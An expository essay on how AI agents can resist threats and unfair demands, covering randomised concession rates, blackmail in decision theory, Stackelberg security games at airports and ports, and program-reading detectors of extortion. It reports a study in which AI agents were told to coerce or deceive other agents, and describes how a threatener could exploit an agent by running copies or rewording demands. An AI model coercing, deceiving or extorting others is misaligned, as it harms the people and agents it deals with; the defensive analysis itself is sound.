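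Under Yudkowsky's rule, the agent accepts a demand for 6 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than 5 on average, so she would do better to ask for 5. The agent gets about 3.3 on average instead of nothing. It accepts a demand for 9 with a probability just under 5/9.

The proposer's expected payoff should fall further as her demand rises, so that if she has already asked for too much, she has no reason to ask for more. If the agent accepted a demand for 6 in 80% of cases and a demand for 9 in 50%, her expected payoffs would be 4.8 and 4.5.

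One formula covers both threats and unfair demands. Let f be what the other party would get without making one, g what she gets if the agent gives in, and c what she loses if it refuses. The agent should give in with a probability below (f + c)/(g + c). For the threat, f is 0, g is 40 and c is 20, so the limit is 1/3. For the demand of 6, f is 5, g is 6 and c is 0, so the limit is 5/6.

The formula allows far more yielding in Chicken. Suppose that when one driver swerves and the other goes straight, the one who swerves gets −1 and the other gets 5. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average. If a rival instead commits to going straight, the agent can swerve with any probability below 102/105, or about 97.1%.

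Suppose the agent swerves 97% of the time when a rival commits to going straight. The rival then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100, or 1.85, which is less than the 2 she would have averaged from the coin toss. The agent averages −3.97, compared with −100 if it never swerved and −1 if it always did. But if it always swerved, every rival who read its code would commit to going straight.

The threat fails to benefit the rival only because the coin toss was available. A rival who expected 0 without committing would gain by committing, and the limit against her would be 95.2%. An agent with this rule should therefore make sure others know it will accept the fair deal. Its owner must also be willing to risk a crash in three cases out of a hundred, and the agent has to keep each random draw secret until it acts.

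### Refusing after the threat has arrived

An owner can easily approve a policy of refusal in advance, but following it is harder once the harm is imminent. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a blackmailer with information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it became public. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment.

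Once the letter arrives, an agent that compares only the consequences from that moment on will pay, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she blackmails it. An updateless agent refuses even after receiving the letter, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. An agent using functional decision theory also refuses, because it considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a particular output. If the output were "refuse", the blackmailer would have predicted that and sent no letter.

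But the agent's choice depends heavily on how accurately the blackmailer predicts its response. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so Yudkowsky and Soares's agent still refuses. It pays if that error rate is above 0.1%. In general, always refusing is better than always paying if the chance that a refuser is still threatened is less than the demand divided by the harm. That limit is 80% for the demand of 40, but only 0.1% for the blackmail letter.

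Conceding at random makes the agent much less dependent on the blackmailer's accuracy. Publication would cost her $1,000,000 too, so blackmail is profitable on average only if the victim pays more than about 99.9% of the time. If the victim pays 99.8% of the time, she loses about $1,000 on average, so she has no reason to start the program. If she starts it anyway, the victim loses about $3,000 on average. This victim does better than one that always pays as long as she makes this mistake less than a third of the time.

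*On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique by one of the paper's referees, calls it insane to refuse in such cases. Suppose you could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you were certain never to face a similar situation again. A policy of refusal might have prevented the blackmail, but the blackmail has happened, and you can no longer avoid it. The critique accepts that an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime should consider how the agent's dispositions affect the threats it will meet. A designer is in the engineer's position, so she can leave the dispute about rationality open, but she does have to make sure that the agent will still refuse when it is threatened.

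An agent doesn't need an unusual decision theory to refuse threats. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2023) points out that an agent following ordinary causal reasoning can commit in advance to whatever policy works best. The referee's critique suggests instead changing what the agent wants, for example by making it vengeful, so that refusing becomes worth the threatened harm.

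If a threatener can read how much the agent values defiance, it can set its demand accordingly. Suppose the agent values defiance at 15. It now refuses the demand of 40, because by paying it would lose 40 plus 15 of satisfaction, which is more than the 50 of harm. But it still pays any demand below 35, so the threatener asks for 34. Placing a fixed value on defiance only lowers the amount the agent will pay. To never pay, the agent must value defiance at least as much as it fears the harm, however large the harm is.

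### Misstated costs and bluffs

A target that concedes with a calculated probability needs to know how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat, and she has a reason to exaggerate. If she convinces the target that she would lose 80 instead of 20, it will think it can safely concede up to two-thirds of the time. At that rate, she gains 20 on average.

The target has to base its concession rate on the lowest loss a threatener might face, not the average. Suppose half of all threateners would lose 5 if refused and half would lose 35. If the target used the average of 20, it would concede up to a third of the time, and at that rate the first group would gain 10 per threat on average. Using 5 instead limits concessions to 5/45, or 11% of the time. If the target can't rule out a loss near zero, it should refuse every time.

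The target can also misjudge what the concession is worth to the threatener. The formula uses the threatener's gain, which may differ from the target's loss. If a password is worth 40 to its owner and 180 to a thief, the bound is 10%.

Bluffing makes these errors worse. If the threatener carries out only half of her threats after a refusal, her average loss per refusal falls from 20 to 10, and the bound falls to 20%. If she never carries them out, any chance of payment makes threatening worthwhile. The target should therefore concede only when it can verify that she is committed to carrying out the threat.

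A threatener loses nothing by carrying out some threats, such as a threat to publish a file she already has. The bound is then zero, and even constant refusal doesn't make her worse off for having tried, so she may or may not leave the target alone. The target needs some other way to make her worse off for threatening, such as retaliation. If she would gain from doing the harm, her announcement is a warning, and the target should judge her demand as it would any other offer.

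### Demands that come back after a refusal

A threatener can repeat her demand. If the target decides at random, with a 30% chance of conceding, and draws again for each message, five messages give her an 83% chance of at least one concession. The target should make one draw per dispute and keep to the result, however often she rewords the demand.

In bargaining, the same weakness is easy to miss because each offer looks new. Suppose an agent dividing 10 with a proposer accepts each unfair demand with a probability just under Yudkowsky's limit. The proposer asks for 9, then lowers her demand by 1 after each refusal until she reaches the fair share of 5. She averages about 8.3, although the rule was meant to hold her to the fair share.

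Refusing all further unfair demands after the first doesn't fix this. The proposer can ask for 9, which the agent accepts a little over half the time, and then ask for 5 if it refuses, for an average of about 7.2. If a is the chance that the agent accepts 9, she gets 9a + 5(1 − a) on average, which is above 5 whenever a is above zero. As long as she can still get the fair deal after a refusal, the agent must never accept an unfair one.

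The agent could haggle first, refusing every unfair offer, and draw at random whether to accept only once it can verify that the other side's offer is final. But a seller may come back with a better offer because her other buyer dropped out, and an agent that treats its refusal as final loses that deal. The agent often can't tell whether she has learned something new or is only trying again.

### Different ideas of fairness

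Yudkowsky's rule starts from a fair division, but the two sides may honestly disagree about what is fair. An earlier version, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, handled this with worse deals instead of random refusals. The agent accepts a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also gets less than a fair bargain would have given them.

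In Yudkowsky's example, you and another agent play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of you gets 12 if you both always cooperate and 8 if you both always defect. The other agent thinks a fair result would be 11 for you and 13 for her. If you accept that, you give everyone a reason to adopt her idea of fairness. If you settle on 10 for you and 11 for her instead, she gains nothing from that idea, because she would have got 12 from mutual cooperation. You both still do better than if you had always defected.

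*Cooperative Oracles* describes a case where both sides want an advantage. Two players would each get 1 by always cooperating, but each thinks that she should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, she insists that the other's payoff fall below 0.8 by a tenth of her own shortfall. The best result they will both accept gives each about 0.77, which is almost a quarter less than they could have had but much better than the zero they would get by defecting.

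A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed a less wasteful method, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. If one agent favours an equal division of 10 and the other thinks she deserves 6, the first gets 4 and the second gets 5, so only 1 is lost. But the second agent gets 5 whatever she claims, so she can reduce the first agent's share without reducing her own. Another commenter warned about "pirates", agents that choose whatever is worse for others when their own payoff is the same. Even a small penalty for larger claims would deter them.

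How steep the penalty should be depends on who else is bargaining. If some agents accept unfair terms, a proposer may profit from making unfair demands of everybody, just as a threatener profits from a few targets that always give in. A steeper penalty discourages such demands but loses more deals when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. Under the limits for dividing 10, talks break down about 17% of the time over a demand for 6 and 44% over a demand for 9. Agents could reduce these losses by revising their ideas of fairness after a refusal, but a rival who knew this would again have a reason to demand too much.

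### Threateners that look like obstacles

If a boulder rolls towards a car, the driver should swerve, because refusing to give way doesn't make boulders less likely to roll towards cars. But if an agent always gives way to things that can't respond to it, a threatener has a reason to become unresponsive. She might delete her ability to reconsider, or send a delegate with no authority to negotiate. Companies do something similar when they have customers complain to staff who can't grant refunds.

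The agent should ask who gains if it gives way, and whether anyone created the obstacle to influence it. A delegate's lack of authority then makes no difference, because the agent is responding to the person who sent the delegate. An agent that can't tell whether someone created the obstacle has to accept one of two errors. In the version of Chicken above, if it swerves 97% of the time regardless of the obstacle, its average payoff when the obstacle is natural is about 3 lower than if it always swerved. But if it always swerves, every rival who reads the rule will disguise herself as a natural obstacle.

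### When the threatener ignores the rule

Each of these rules deters threats only if the threatener responds to the target's policy. DiGiovanni's main objection is that the threatener may not. The target refuses regardless of what the threatener has committed to, because otherwise the threatener could exploit it. The threatener can reason the same way and threaten regardless of the target's policy, because otherwise the target could deter her. A refusal rule solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it or the threatener makes her best response to it, and DiGiovanni sees no good reason to be confident of either.

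Updateless reasoning doesn't remove this symmetry. If neither agent lets its choice depend on the other's demands, they are back in a game of Chicken where both move at once. Each has a reason to go straight if it expects the other to swerve, and their expectations may not match. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that agents reconsider a commitment when they become aware of possibilities they had never thought of. DiGiovanni accepts that this would prevent some foolish commitments but wouldn't prevent a clash between two agents that understand the situation and hope to win.

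In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still act as its earlier self would have wanted. The post's author agrees, but replies that the agent must still decide whether its actions should depend on what it learns. If they do, the agent can avoid a fight with someone who can't back down, but others can also exploit it. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on what the agent believes about other agents, and two intelligent agents may start with different beliefs.

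The target could still have an advantage for several reasons. All targets benefit when threateners expect refusals, so they share an interest in publishing similar rules. DiGiovanni notes that more kinds of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones, which makes unfair demands riskier. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* adds that agents that risk everything on others giving way may not survive for long, though agents that always adapt may lose most of their resources to exploitation.

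Other considerations favour the threatener, who chooses the threat and can make the harm large compared with the demand. If she backed the demand of 40 with a harm of 400 instead of 50, refusing would be the better policy only if it had more than a 90% chance of deterring her, up from 20%. Conceding at random helps here only if carrying out the threat would hurt her badly too. Some threateners also have little to lose from a fight, or good reason to think that most targets will give in.

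Greater intelligence may not be enough for agents to coordinate. Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to find a way, but *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* compares this to beating a copy of yourself at Go, which doesn't get easier as you improve. Smarter agents get better at cooperating, but also at taking a larger share. DiGiovanni still thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but considers the usual arguments for this overconfident.

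A readable rule breaks the symmetry between the target and the threatener if the threatener reads it before committing to a threat. A designer therefore gains more from publishing the rule early than from refining the probability in it.

Threateners' expectations will also depend on how agents behave. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had AI agents try to coerce others into approving proposals that deserved rejection. The coercing agents had tools for imposing costs on the reviewer or putting a named person at risk. When reviewers rejected a proposal after a threat, they pointed out the coercion 80% of the time, and 77% of the time they said it had no bearing on their decision. Instructing an agent to coerce raised approvals by about 6 percentage points, compared with 31 for instructing it to deceive.

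Threats had more effect when the agents were negotiating as equals over a meeting time. Agents told to coerce got the slot they wanted in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% without such instructions. But up to 44.7% of the runs ended with no meeting, which was worse for both sides. In those runs, the target had often offered a compromise and the coercing agent had held out for more.

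## Randomising under a published policy

A target of extortion that concedes 30% of the time can publish that figure, but it has to keep each draw secret until it acts. The best-developed theory of this position is that of Stackelberg security games, in which others know an agent's policy but not its next action. The leader is a defender, such as a police force, that has too few guards to cover every target and commits to a randomised policy. The follower is an attacker, who moves second. She watches the defender until she knows its odds, then attacks the target she expects to gain most from. An and Tambe's *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview* describes defenders of airports and ports that may keep the same odds for months.

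### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 4 and 2. An attack fails if the target is guarded and otherwise succeeds, in which case the guard loses what the attacker gains. If the guard always stands at the first target, the attacker takes the second and the guard loses 2. Choosing where to stand by tossing a fair coin is no improvement, because an attack on the first target then succeeds half the time and gains 2 on average.

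The guard does best by making the two targets equally attractive to the attacker. If it covers the first with probability p, she gains 4(1 − p) on average by attacking the first and 2p by attacking the second. These are equal when p is 2/3, and the guard then loses 4/3 on average, whichever target she chooses. At any other p, she could gain more than 4/3 on average by attacking one of the targets.

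Even an attacker who knows these odds exactly can gain no more than 4/3 on average. If she can also see where the guard is standing today, she attacks the other target. That is the second target on two days out of three and the first target otherwise, so she gains 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 4, or 8/3, on average. A guard who always stood at the first target would lose only 2. The randomised policy is therefore optimal against an attacker who knows only the odds, but worse than not randomising against one who can predict the draw.

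### Committing to a mixture

In a zero-sum game like this one, publishing the best odds neither helps nor hurts the defender, because it would use the same odds if it couldn't commit. In other games, the player who commits (the leader) can gain by doing so. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives the following example, with the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
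|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader gets 1 more from Top than from Bottom whatever the follower does, so without commitment the follower expects Top and plays Left, and each gets 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other. If the leader commits to Bottom, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2.

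The leader can do better still by committing to a probability for each move. Suppose it plays Top 49% of the time. The follower averages 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so she still plays Right, and the leader averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probability of Top rises towards one half, the leader's average payoff approaches 2.5. At exactly one half, both responses give the follower the same average, and the leader gets 2.5 if she plays Right.

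Here too, the follower must not see the draw. If she did, she would answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right, and an even mixture would earn the leader 1.5, less than it gets by always playing Bottom.

Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a fast method for finding the best mixture in 2006. It relies on the fact that a follower who has seen the odds has no need to randomise herself, so the leader can consider her possible responses one at a time:

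1. Pick one of the follower's responses.
2. Consider only the mixtures to which it is a best response, and find the one that pays the leader most. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.
3. Do the same for every other response, and keep the mixture with the highest payoff.

For the game above, this means solving two linear programs.

| Response | Mixtures to which it is a best response | Best of these for the leader | Leader's payoff |
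|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Top at least half the time | Always Top | 1 |
| Right | Top at most half the time | Top half the time | 2.5 |

Trying every mixture would be impractical in larger games. Even if a leader with ten actions considered only whole percentages, it would have about 4.3 trillion mixtures to compare. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) describes the same method for defending computer systems.

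Committing to the best mixture never hurts the leader if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader can publish the odds it uses in any equilibrium of the game without commitment. The follower's strategy in that equilibrium is still a best response, so the leader gets at least as much as before, and other odds may give it more. If the follower may break ties differently, the leader's payoff could lie anywhere in a range. But von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that this range is at least as good for the leader as the range of its equilibrium payoffs without commitment.

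The guarantee covers only leaders that can commit to any mixture of actions. An agent that could commit only to a single action would do badly in rock-paper-scissors if it announced that it always plays rock. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* finds that a leader that can commit only to certain sets of actions may get less than its lowest payoff without commitment. If an agent can bind only part of its behaviour, for example because others can verify its prompt but not its weights, its designer can't assume that a partial commitment is better than none.

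The best mixture can also be fragile. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) divides the leader's possible mixtures into regions, one for each follower response. When the best choice is a true mixture, it usually lies on a border between two regions. In the example, if Left is worth slightly more to the follower than the leader believed, she plays Left against the even mixture. The leader then gets 0.5, half of what it would have got without committing. According to *Pure or Unstable* (2026), an optimal commitment typically either uses a single action or is unstable.

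A leader can make itself safer by choosing probabilities further from the point where the follower is indifferent between Left and Right. If it plays Top 45% of the time, it gets 2.45, and the follower keeps playing Right unless Left is worth over 22% more to her than the leader thought.

### Airports, flights and harbours

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program that solves a security game to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols. Before that, they set up one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order, so anyone who watched long enough could predict the next location.

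*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) collected the evidence on how well ARMOR worked. In ARMOR's own model of the airport, three dog teams following its schedule gave better protection than six choosing terminals uniformly at random. This result assumes that attackers behave as the model predicts. In laboratory games, volunteers were given anywhere from no information to complete information about the defence, then tried to steal treasure guarded by pirates. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform randomisation in every condition.

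The results from the airport are harder to interpret. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms, but nobody knows how many the old schedule would have found. Deterrence matters most for a published policy, but Taylor and colleagues explain that it is generally impossible to measure directly, because that would mean counting attacks that didn't happen. They also argue that wide television and newspaper coverage did not weaken the system, since ARMOR's schedules are designed for attackers who know the odds.

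Experts had to estimate the model's payoffs, and in principle small errors in such estimates can completely change the best schedule. In one test, multiplying the police's losses from successful attacks by four didn't change the schedule with one or three checkpoints, and changed it slightly with two.

The US Federal Air Marshals Service has used a similar program, IRIS, since October 2009 to decide which international flights its marshals take. The number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of flights. An and Tambe explain that this made ARMOR's algorithm unusable, so IRIS needed a faster one.

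In April 2011, the US Coast Guard adopted a third system, PROTECT, for its boat patrols in Boston. Shieh, An and colleagues compared the patrols before and after the change in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (2012). Before, crews patrolled far more on one day of the week than on another, and on some days they visited valuable targets less often than minor ones. With PROTECT, there was no longer a quiet day, and crews visited the valuable targets steadily all week.

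A Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists judged that the patrols had become a better deterrent. Crews also reported more illicit activity in the port, where there had been no documented reports before, even though the Coast Guard had added no boats. But the crews had also received better guidance on how to patrol, so these improvements can't all be attributed to PROTECT. By 2016, the Coast Guard was also using PROTECT in New York, Los Angeles and Houston, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016).

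Over one 60-day period, PROTECT scheduled no patrols to start at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m., and a user asked whether the program was broken. Shieh and colleagues explained that random draws often leave gaps. If the program picks one of 24 starting hours at random each day, the chance that it never picks a given hour in 60 days is about 8%, so we should expect about two missing hours. Someone who sees only an agent's actions would have similar trouble checking whether it follows its published odds.

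### Reading the odds or predicting the draw

An opponent may be able to predict an AI agent's next action by running a copy of it, which is usually impossible with a human guard. Kovařík and colleagues distinguish a reader who learns only the probabilities of an agent's actions from one who learns which action it will take. If a program plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, knowing those odds doesn't help its opponent, but she can win every round if she can predict each move.

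A program or AI agent should also make its random draw as late as possible, after the reader has settled on her own move. If the program's owner instead writes three programs, one for each move, and picks one at random to send, the overall odds are the same, but anyone who reads the program he sent knows what it will play. An AI agent's owner who chooses at random between a strict prompt and a lenient one has the same problem if the prompt leaks after he has chosen.

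However, hiding the draw can make an agent harder to trust. In a version of the trust game that Kovařík and colleagues analyse, Alice can lend $100,000 to a robot's owner. She and the owner each gain $20,000 if the robot cooperates, and she loses the $100,000 if it defects. She can pay $2,000 to learn the probability that it will cooperate. Once she has paid, she will trust any robot that cooperates more than five times in six, because she gains on average by doing so. The owner therefore has no reason to set the rate much higher, and might choose 83.5%. Trusting that robot earns Alice an average of only 0.835 × 20 − 0.165 × 100 = 0.2 thousand dollars, or $200, so the information isn't worth $2,000. But if she doesn't buy it, the owner does better by sending a robot that always defects. The only equilibrium is for Alice to refuse to lend. If she could predict the robot's action itself, she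 and the owner could sometimes reach a deal.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, if the agent sees the reader's move before it acts, letting the reader learn only the agent's odds never creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides. A negotiating agent that replies to offers does see the other side's move first, so publishing its odds alone probably won't attract partners who would have to spend something to read them.

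Giving Alice a safer option can restore cooperation. Suppose she can also make a smaller deal, in which each side gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates and she loses $25,000 if it defects. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she prefers the smaller deal. That deal is worse for the owner, so he has a reason to keep the rate at 88%, where the full deal is worth about $5,900 to her. This is enough to pay for a look, and both sides can profit if looking is cheap.

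Hidden draws sometimes make a deal possible. In the joint project with a password, the second player refused because her partner could predict her password and steal her share. If he can learn only the odds, she can protect the money with a randomly generated password, and both can profit.

### Keeping the draw secret

Programs usually compute their "random" draws from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who has the seed and the code can compute the same draws. The target that concedes 30% of the time to a demand for 40 deters a threatener who knows only the odds. A threatener who has the seed makes the threat only when the target is about to concede. She collects 40 in 30% of encounters, an average of 12 per encounter, and never has to carry out a threat.

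A target that never concedes makes no random draws that could leak, and in this example it loses only slightly more than one that randomises when someone threatens anyway. A designer who has any real doubt about keeping the draws secret should therefore make the target refuse every time.

Designers can also make draws predictable by accident. For example, they might compute the draw from the text of the demand, to keep to one draw per dispute without storing anything. A threatener with a copy of the agent can then reword the demand until the draw favours her. If the agent has a 30% chance of conceding on each draw, ten wordings give her a 97% chance of finding one that works. The agent should instead draw from a source that no copy contains, such as a hardware random number generator, and record the result.

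If a copy makes its own independent draws, running it repeatedly reveals only the odds, which the agent wants her to know anyway. But she may stop too soon and misjudge them. The target above is safe only if she believes that it concedes less than a third of the time. If she runs a copy five times, she has a 47% chance of seeing two or more concessions, which suggests a rate of at least 40%. Even after 100 runs, she has a 22% chance of observing a rate above a third. She may then make a threat that she would have avoided if she had known the true odds, and the target loses 47 on average.

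A larger margin reduces the risk that sampling misleads her. If the target concedes 10% of the time, the chance of two or more concessions in five runs falls to 8%, and if it never concedes, the risk is zero however many runs she makes. Kovařík and colleagues leave the case of readers who learn by sampling to future work. Until someone works it out, publishing the rate in a form readers can verify seems safer than letting them estimate it.

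### Readers who see badly

Bagwell's 1995 result shows how a commitment can fail when readers observe it imperfectly. Suppose the follower in Conitzer's game sees the leader's row correctly 99% of the time, and both players expect the leader to play Bottom. If the follower sees Top, she concludes that she has misread it and plays Right anyway. The leader can then get 3 by playing Top, so the leader has no reason to play Bottom as expected. The only equilibrium without randomisation gives each player 1, as if the leader had never committed.

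If both sides randomise, the leader can keep nearly all of its advantage. In one equilibrium, the leader plays Bottom 99% of the time, and the follower plays Left about half the time when she sees Top. The leader's average payoff is then 1.99. But the players may reach the other equilibrium instead.

The problem arises because the leader can change its row, so the follower relies on her expectations when they conflict with what she observes. If the agent has published a policy and proved that it is running that policy, the follower doesn't have to guess. But if she can't check which version is running, her doubts may leave the agent no better off than if it had published nothing.

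The guard with two targets doesn't have this problem, because it loses at most 4/3 on average whatever the attacker believes. Mistaken attackers may even help a defender. PROTECT assumes that attackers usually pick the best target but sometimes choose a worse one. In simulations, Shieh and colleagues let attackers misjudge the chance that a target was guarded by up to 10 or 20 percentage points. PROTECT's policy did better with these errors than without them, because some attackers moved to targets where they did less damage. A policy that assumed perfectly rational attackers did no better with the errors, and sometimes did worse. A target of extortion has less to gain from mistakes, because it already loses nothing when threateners read its rule correctly.

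### Readers who pretend

To find the best policy, the leader needs to know what the follower wants, which it may try to learn from her behaviour. An and Tambe describe systems that do this to protect wildlife and fisheries. Poachers strike repeatedly, so the defenders can study the record and revise their patrols. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) and *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) consider followers who exploit such leaders by behaving as if they wanted something else.

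In Conitzer's game, suppose the follower acts, while the leader is learning, as if Left against Top were worth 9 to her instead of 1. She then plays Right only when the leader plays Bottom at least 90% of the time. The leader learns this and settles on 90%, so it gets 2.1 instead of 2.5 and she gets 0.9 instead of 0.5. By exaggerating further, she can push the leader close to always playing Bottom, which removes almost everything it had gained by randomising.

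A guard can lose more than this to deception. Suppose two targets are worth 4 and 2, but an attacker behaves for months as if they were worth 2 and 4 to her. The guard concludes that it can steer her to the second target by covering the first just over a third of the time. It expects to lose only 2/3 on average, because it covers the second target almost two-thirds of the time. When she attacks the first target instead, it loses almost 8/3 on average. If it had ignored her behaviour and kept covering the first target 2/3 of the time and the second 1/3, it would have lost 4/3.

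A threatener could do the same to an agent that keeps raising its concession rate while nobody threatens it. Against the demand for 40, the agent is safe only up to a rate of one-third. The threatener can wait until the rate reaches two-thirds, then gain 20 on average from each threat until the agent lowers the rate again. An agent that adjusts its rate automatically should treat a lack of threats as weak evidence that the rate is safe, and its designer should set a maximum that doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

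### Attackers who can commit

The biggest difference between security games and extortion is that the attacker in a security game only responds to the defender's policy and never accepts a loss to change it. Kovařík and colleagues note that a reader could do something like extortion when two responses are equally good for her, by choosing the one that hurts the agent more. The agent can generally prevent this by changing its odds slightly so that she strictly prefers the response it wants. For the airport, Taylor and colleagues found that how attackers chose between equally good targets made little difference.

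An extortionist may be willing to give up more than that. Suppose that before the leader publishes its odds, the follower in Conitzer's game commits to playing Right if the leader always plays Bottom, and Left if it ever plays Top. The leader's best response is to always play Bottom, which gives the leader 2 and the follower 1.

She would lose very little by carrying out her threat. If the leader plays Top 49% of the time anyway, punishing it reduces her payoff from 0.51 to 0.49 and the leader's from 2.49 to 0.49. The closer the leader comes to its best mixture, the less she loses by punishing it. If it plays Top only 30% of the time, she loses 0.4 by punishing it, and it gets 2.3 if she doesn't. So if the leader leaves a margin for mistakes about the follower's payoffs, she also loses more by carrying out a threat.

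A follower who has bound herself looks to the leader much like one who is only pretending, because both play Left when Right would give them a higher payoff. The pretender will go back to Right once the leader stops adjusting to her, but the bound follower won't. A leader that can't verify which it faces therefore doesn't know whether refusing to adjust will work.

The usual model fixes in advance who leads and who follows, but a target and a threatener may each try to become the leader. *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (2019) studies games in which several players can commit.

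In a zero-sum game, Conitzer explains, the defender's best commitment is also the policy that does best in the worst case, so the guard loses no more than 4/3 on average even to an attacker who has bound herself. The Coast Guard's model of Boston was zero-sum.

For a target of extortion, these are different policies. If the threatener who demands 40 makes the threat only when that is its best response, the target loses nothing as long as it concedes less than a third of the time. But conceding every time does best in the worst case, because it limits the loss to 40 instead of 50, and a threatener who reads that policy will make the threat.

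A port can therefore publish its patrol odds without knowing whether attackers can commit. But a target of extortion has to estimate how many threateners will carry out their threats regardless of its policy, and the success of randomised patrols doesn't help it do so.

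## Detecting and punishing extortionists when both sides are readable

A target that can also read the threatener's program can check whether she is making the threat only because she expects it to work. If so, the target can refuse, stop trading with her or punish her in some other way. Conditional cooperators similarly read a partner's program and defect if it would defect, so mutual readability might also protect targets of extortion.

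### A program that recognises extortion

Suppose the threatener and the target can also trade, which earns each of them 10. As before, she can demand 40, and punishing a refusal does 50 of harm and costs her 20. The target could run the following program, which I'll call the detector:

```
if program T makes a demand and announces harm:
    S = T without the lines that make demands
    if S would do the harm anyway:
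        treat the demand as an offer
    otherwise:
        refuse, and don't trade with T
otherwise:
    trade with T
```

If she would do the harm without demanding anything, her announcement is only a warning, and paying her to stop may be worthwhile.

A threatener's program may threaten only targets that would concede. To predict the target's response, it runs a copy of the target's detector. The copy removes the demands from the threatener's program, finds that what remains does no harm, and refuses to concede. The threatener's program therefore makes no threat, and the two trade. The programs don't keep running each other forever, because the version without demands doesn't need to predict the target's response.

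Another program threatens everyone and punishes every refusal. It would have no refusals to punish if it made no demands, so the detector refuses again. This time the program does the harm anyway. In the table, the threatener's payoff comes first, and a target that always pays also trades with everyone.

| Threatener's program | Against a target that always pays | Against the detector |
|---|---|---|
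| Never threatens | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Threatens only those who would concede | 50, −30 | 10, 10 |
| Always threatens | 50, −30 | −20, −50 |

A simpler test, which checks whether the threatener spares targets that never pay, would get the last program wrong. This program harms them too, so the harm would look like something it does regardless of payment. Its owner chose it because she expected most targets to pay, but that expectation doesn't appear in the code.

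Threatening everyone is less attractive if detectors refuse to trade with threateners. If detectors traded with everyone, it would be profitable when more than a third of targets always pay. With the refusal, more than 43% must always pay.

Like any commitment to refuse, the detector works only against a threatener who takes it into account before choosing her own program. If she has already deployed the program that always threatens, the detector can predict the harm from her code but cannot avoid it.

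### The folk theorem for program games

Each side's best program depends on which program the other side has chosen, so several pairs can be stable. A folk theorem describes the whole range of stable outcomes. Tennenholtz proves that the payoffs players can get in a program equilibrium are exactly those that meet two conditions:

- They are feasible, meaning that the players could get them by some choice of actions, possibly randomised.
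- They are individually rational, meaning that no player gets less than the lowest payoff the others could hold her to if she responded as well as she could. For player i, this is the minimum, over everything the others might do, of the maximum she can get in reply.

In the proof, every player submits the same program. It lists each player's agreed action and, for each player, the actions the others can take to hold down that player's payoff. If all the programs match, everyone plays their agreed action. If one player's program differs, the others punish that player.

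In the threat example without trade, the target can limit the threatener's payoff to 0 by refusing, but no lower, because she can always choose not to threaten. If she harms only those who refuse, she can push the target's payoff down to −40, but no lower, because it can always pay. Both of the following pairs are program equilibria.

| | No threats | Threats made and paid |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's program | Threatens only those who would concede | Always threatens and punishes refusals |
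| Target's program | The detector | Pays demands of up to 40 |
| Payoffs | 0, 0 | 40, −40 |
| If only the threatener switches | She gets at most 0 | She gets at most 40 |
| If only the target switches | It gets at most 0 | It gets at most −40 |

Every average payment between 0 and 40 is stable too. For example, the threatener's program might threaten a quarter of the time if it recognises the agreed target program, and otherwise threaten every time and punish refusals. The target's program pays if it recognises the agreed threatener program and refuses otherwise. The target then loses 10 on average, and neither side can do better by switching programs.

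A threatener can make her threat credible by submitting a program that automatically punishes refusal. Without such a program, game theorists would usually dismiss the equilibrium in which the target always pays, because the threatener would rather walk away than punish a refusal. Mutual readability doesn't remove this equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises survives however much the programs can read of each other, because the players can submit programs that ignore what they read.

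*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the range of stable outcomes in two-player games to those that require the players to coordinate their random choices. In one example, each player fights or gives way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. Players who randomise separately can average at most 3.125 each, because they sometimes both fight or both give way. If they toss a coin to decide who fights, each averages 5.

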